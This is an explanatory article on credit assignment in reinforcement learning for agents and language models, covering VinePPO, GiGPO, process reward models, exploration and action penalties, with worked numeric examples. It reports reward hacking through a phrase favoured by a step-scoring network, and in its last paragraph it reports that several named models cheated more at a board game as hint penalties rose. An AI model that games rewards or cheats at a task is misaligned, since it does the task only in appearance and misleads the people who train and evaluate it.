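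*Look Back* (2026) builds on this approach by training a model of the environment to predict what would have happened after a different action, and using those predictions as a baseline. The baseline can only be as good as the model. If the model has learned that charges follow spins, it will predict fewer charges when the agent doesn't spin.

These methods reduce the noise that causes superstitions. The experiments measured scores and learning speed but did not count useless habits, so they are indirect evidence that the methods prevent superstition.

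### Continuing an answer from every step

Language models allow a more direct estimate. Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *VinePPO*, took an unfinished answer, had the model complete it several times and counted how many completions were correct. They did this before and after every step of the reasoning:

credit for a step = success rate after it − success rate before it

If four of eight completions sampled from just before an irrelevant remark are correct, and four of eight sampled from just after it are correct, the remark gets zero credit. If the next step contains the crucial idea and all eight completions sampled after it are correct, that step gets +0.5. Kazemnejad and colleagues found that most steps in mathematics answers had little or no effect on the chance of success, so GRPO, which gives every token in an answer equal credit, must reward a lot of text that did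 not help.

The estimates are right on average but noisy. With eight completions at each point and a true success rate of one half, the estimate for a useless remark is typically off by about 0.25. Reducing this error to 0.05 would take 200 completions at each point.

Even eight completions per step take a lot of computation. If an answer has ten equal steps, completing it eight times from the start of each step produces about 44 answers' worth of extra text. Kazemnejad and colleagues report that each round of training was generally slower than with other methods, but the model needed fewer rounds. Their method matched the other methods' best scores in less total time, in one case as little as a third. They tested two models, with 1.1 billion and 7 billion parameters, on school and competition mathematics.

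In the same study, the value network that PPO normally uses to evaluate unfinished answers was barely better than chance at identifying the best of several possible next steps. This may explain why GRPO, which has no such network, often does just as well.

The method requires returning the agent to an earlier point. That is easy when the state is only text, but an agent that has sent an email or paid a bill cannot go back and try again. Its developers would need a simulated copy of everything it can change.

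### Rewards for single steps

Several methods use less compute by estimating the value of a step without completing the answer many times. GiGPO, for example, compares actions taken from the same state in different runs, so the model doesn't have to generate extra text. Suppose an agent makes eight attempts to buy something on a simulated website. Six reach the same confirmation page and eventually succeed, but three of these submit the form a second time before they stop. GRPO gives the second submission positive credit because it occurs only in successful runs. GiGPO compares submitting again with stopping at the same page. Both choices led to success, so the second submission gets zero credit, or slightly negative credit if discounting penalizes the extra step.

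This comparison can fail when pages look the same but were reached through different histories. If the runs that stopped after one submission happened to be the ones that had ordered the wrong item, the second submission would seem to help. Many states also occur in only one run, so there is nothing to compare them with. *AdaStep* (2026) adjusts how much weight the comparison gets in each state. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) mixes step credit with credit for the whole run, so the second submission may keep some of its accidental credit.

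*Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) identifies an important part of each run and gives it extra credit. The rest of the run still gets the usual GRPO credit, so a useless action there gets as much credit as before when the run succeeds.

*Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) applies hindsight credit to language models. It estimates h by telling the model how the run ended and measuring the probability it then assigns to each action. This avoids training another network, but it relies on what the model has learned about cause and effect. Suppose a model searches the web half the time, and the probability of a search rises to 0.6 when the model is told that the answer was correct. The search then gets a credit of 0.6/0.5 − 1 = 0.2, even if the model didn't use the results.

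Another option is a process reward model, a network that scores each step of an answer. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey, argues that these networks assign credit, because their scores divide the final reward among the steps. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) describes one version, PRIME, that learns to score steps from final outcomes alone. If a phrase happened to be common in correct answers, such a network could superstitiously learn to reward the phrase itself. The model being trained could then hack the reward by using the phrase.

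According to *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), most methods still wait until the end of an answer and give every token the same signal, instead of scoring single steps. The paper describes it as an open question whether methods that rely more on predictions made along the way would do better.

### Forced exploration and varied conditions

Better credit assignment stops a useless habit from growing, but developers may also want the agent to experience what happens without the habit. They can do this by blocking the action in some training episodes. If the habit is a long detour, they have to block all of it, because random exploration seldom produces the particular sequence of actions needed to skip it.

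Exploration may not remove a habit that doesn't reduce the agent's reward, as with the turning robot. Forcing an agent to act at random can also create new habits. A robot that sometimes lurches sideways during training may learn to stay well away from the stairs, and may keep avoiding them after the lurching stops.

Varied training conditions are meant to break false associations. *Seeing is not Believing* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a self-driving car that meets heavy traffic by day and light traffic at night. Human activity causes this pattern, but the car cannot observe that activity directly and may learn to treat brightness as a sign of heavy traffic. It could then fail in heavy traffic at night.

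A common way to make an agent robust is to prepare it for the worst conditions within a set distance of those in training. Ding and colleagues point out that a small distance may not include busy nights, while a large one makes the agent too cautious. They instead vary the hidden cause, which changes traffic and brightness in realistic combinations. They prove that in some tasks the usual approach loses at least an eighth of the maximum possible reward compared with theirs, whatever distance the designers choose. Their method also did better than the alternatives on eight driving and robot-arm tasks.

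This mainly remedies causal confusion, and it assumes that the hidden cause affects what the agent sees but does not directly affect the reward. Counterexamples had a similar effect in the experiment by Yang and colleagues, where needless searches largely disappeared once at least 30 per cent of the questions with the cue were mathematics problems.

Varying the training environment is less effective at removing a superstition if reward never depends on the action. Developers could put a robot that spins to get charged in a hundred different rooms, but if a timer runs the charger in all of them, spinning will never make it miss a charge. Developers also have to know what to vary. An agent that submits forms twice will keep doing so if every practice website ignores the second submission.

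### A small price on every action

Penalizing actions gives the agent a reason to drop a habit that would not otherwise lower its reward. If each spin reduces the robot's reward by 0.01, standing still becomes the better choice. Some methods penalize only certain actions. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning*, for example, includes a penalty for invalid actions, but this would not discourage a valid action that achieves nothing.

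The penalty also applies to useful precautions. Suppose an agent that makes payments can check the account number first. Without the check, one payment in 200 goes to the wrong account and earns a reward of 0 instead of 1, so the check adds 0.005 on average. If the penalty is 0.01 per check, the agent earns more reward by skipping it. A penalty of 0.001 should leave the check worthwhile.

GRPO can still discourage the check when checking lowers the reward by only 0.001. Suppose the agent makes eight attempts at each payment and checks the number in four of them. In 98 per cent of groups, all eight payments go through, so the attempts with a check earn 0.999 and the others earn 1. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the checked attempts get an advantage of −1 and the unchecked ones get +1. In the remaining groups, an unchecked payment fails, but each checked attempt gets an advantage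 of only about +0.38. On balance, training strongly discourages the check, even though its expected benefit is five times the reward it gives up.

Without that division, the average update makes the check more likely, because the rare failures count in proportion to the reward they lose. *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* uses advantages without the division. The agent would still need many payments to learn the check's benefit, because most groups would contain no failure.

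Penalizing a behavior may also lead an agent to do something worse. In Gerson and Aditya's board-game experiments, o3, GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro took fewer hints and cheated more as the penalty for a hint rose. They almost never took one when the penalty was 11 points, which made a win with one hint worth no more than a loss. Less capable models, including OpenAI's o3-mini, often took the hint even then. The researchers stated the penalty in the instructions and did not train the models on it, so the result does not show what training would do.
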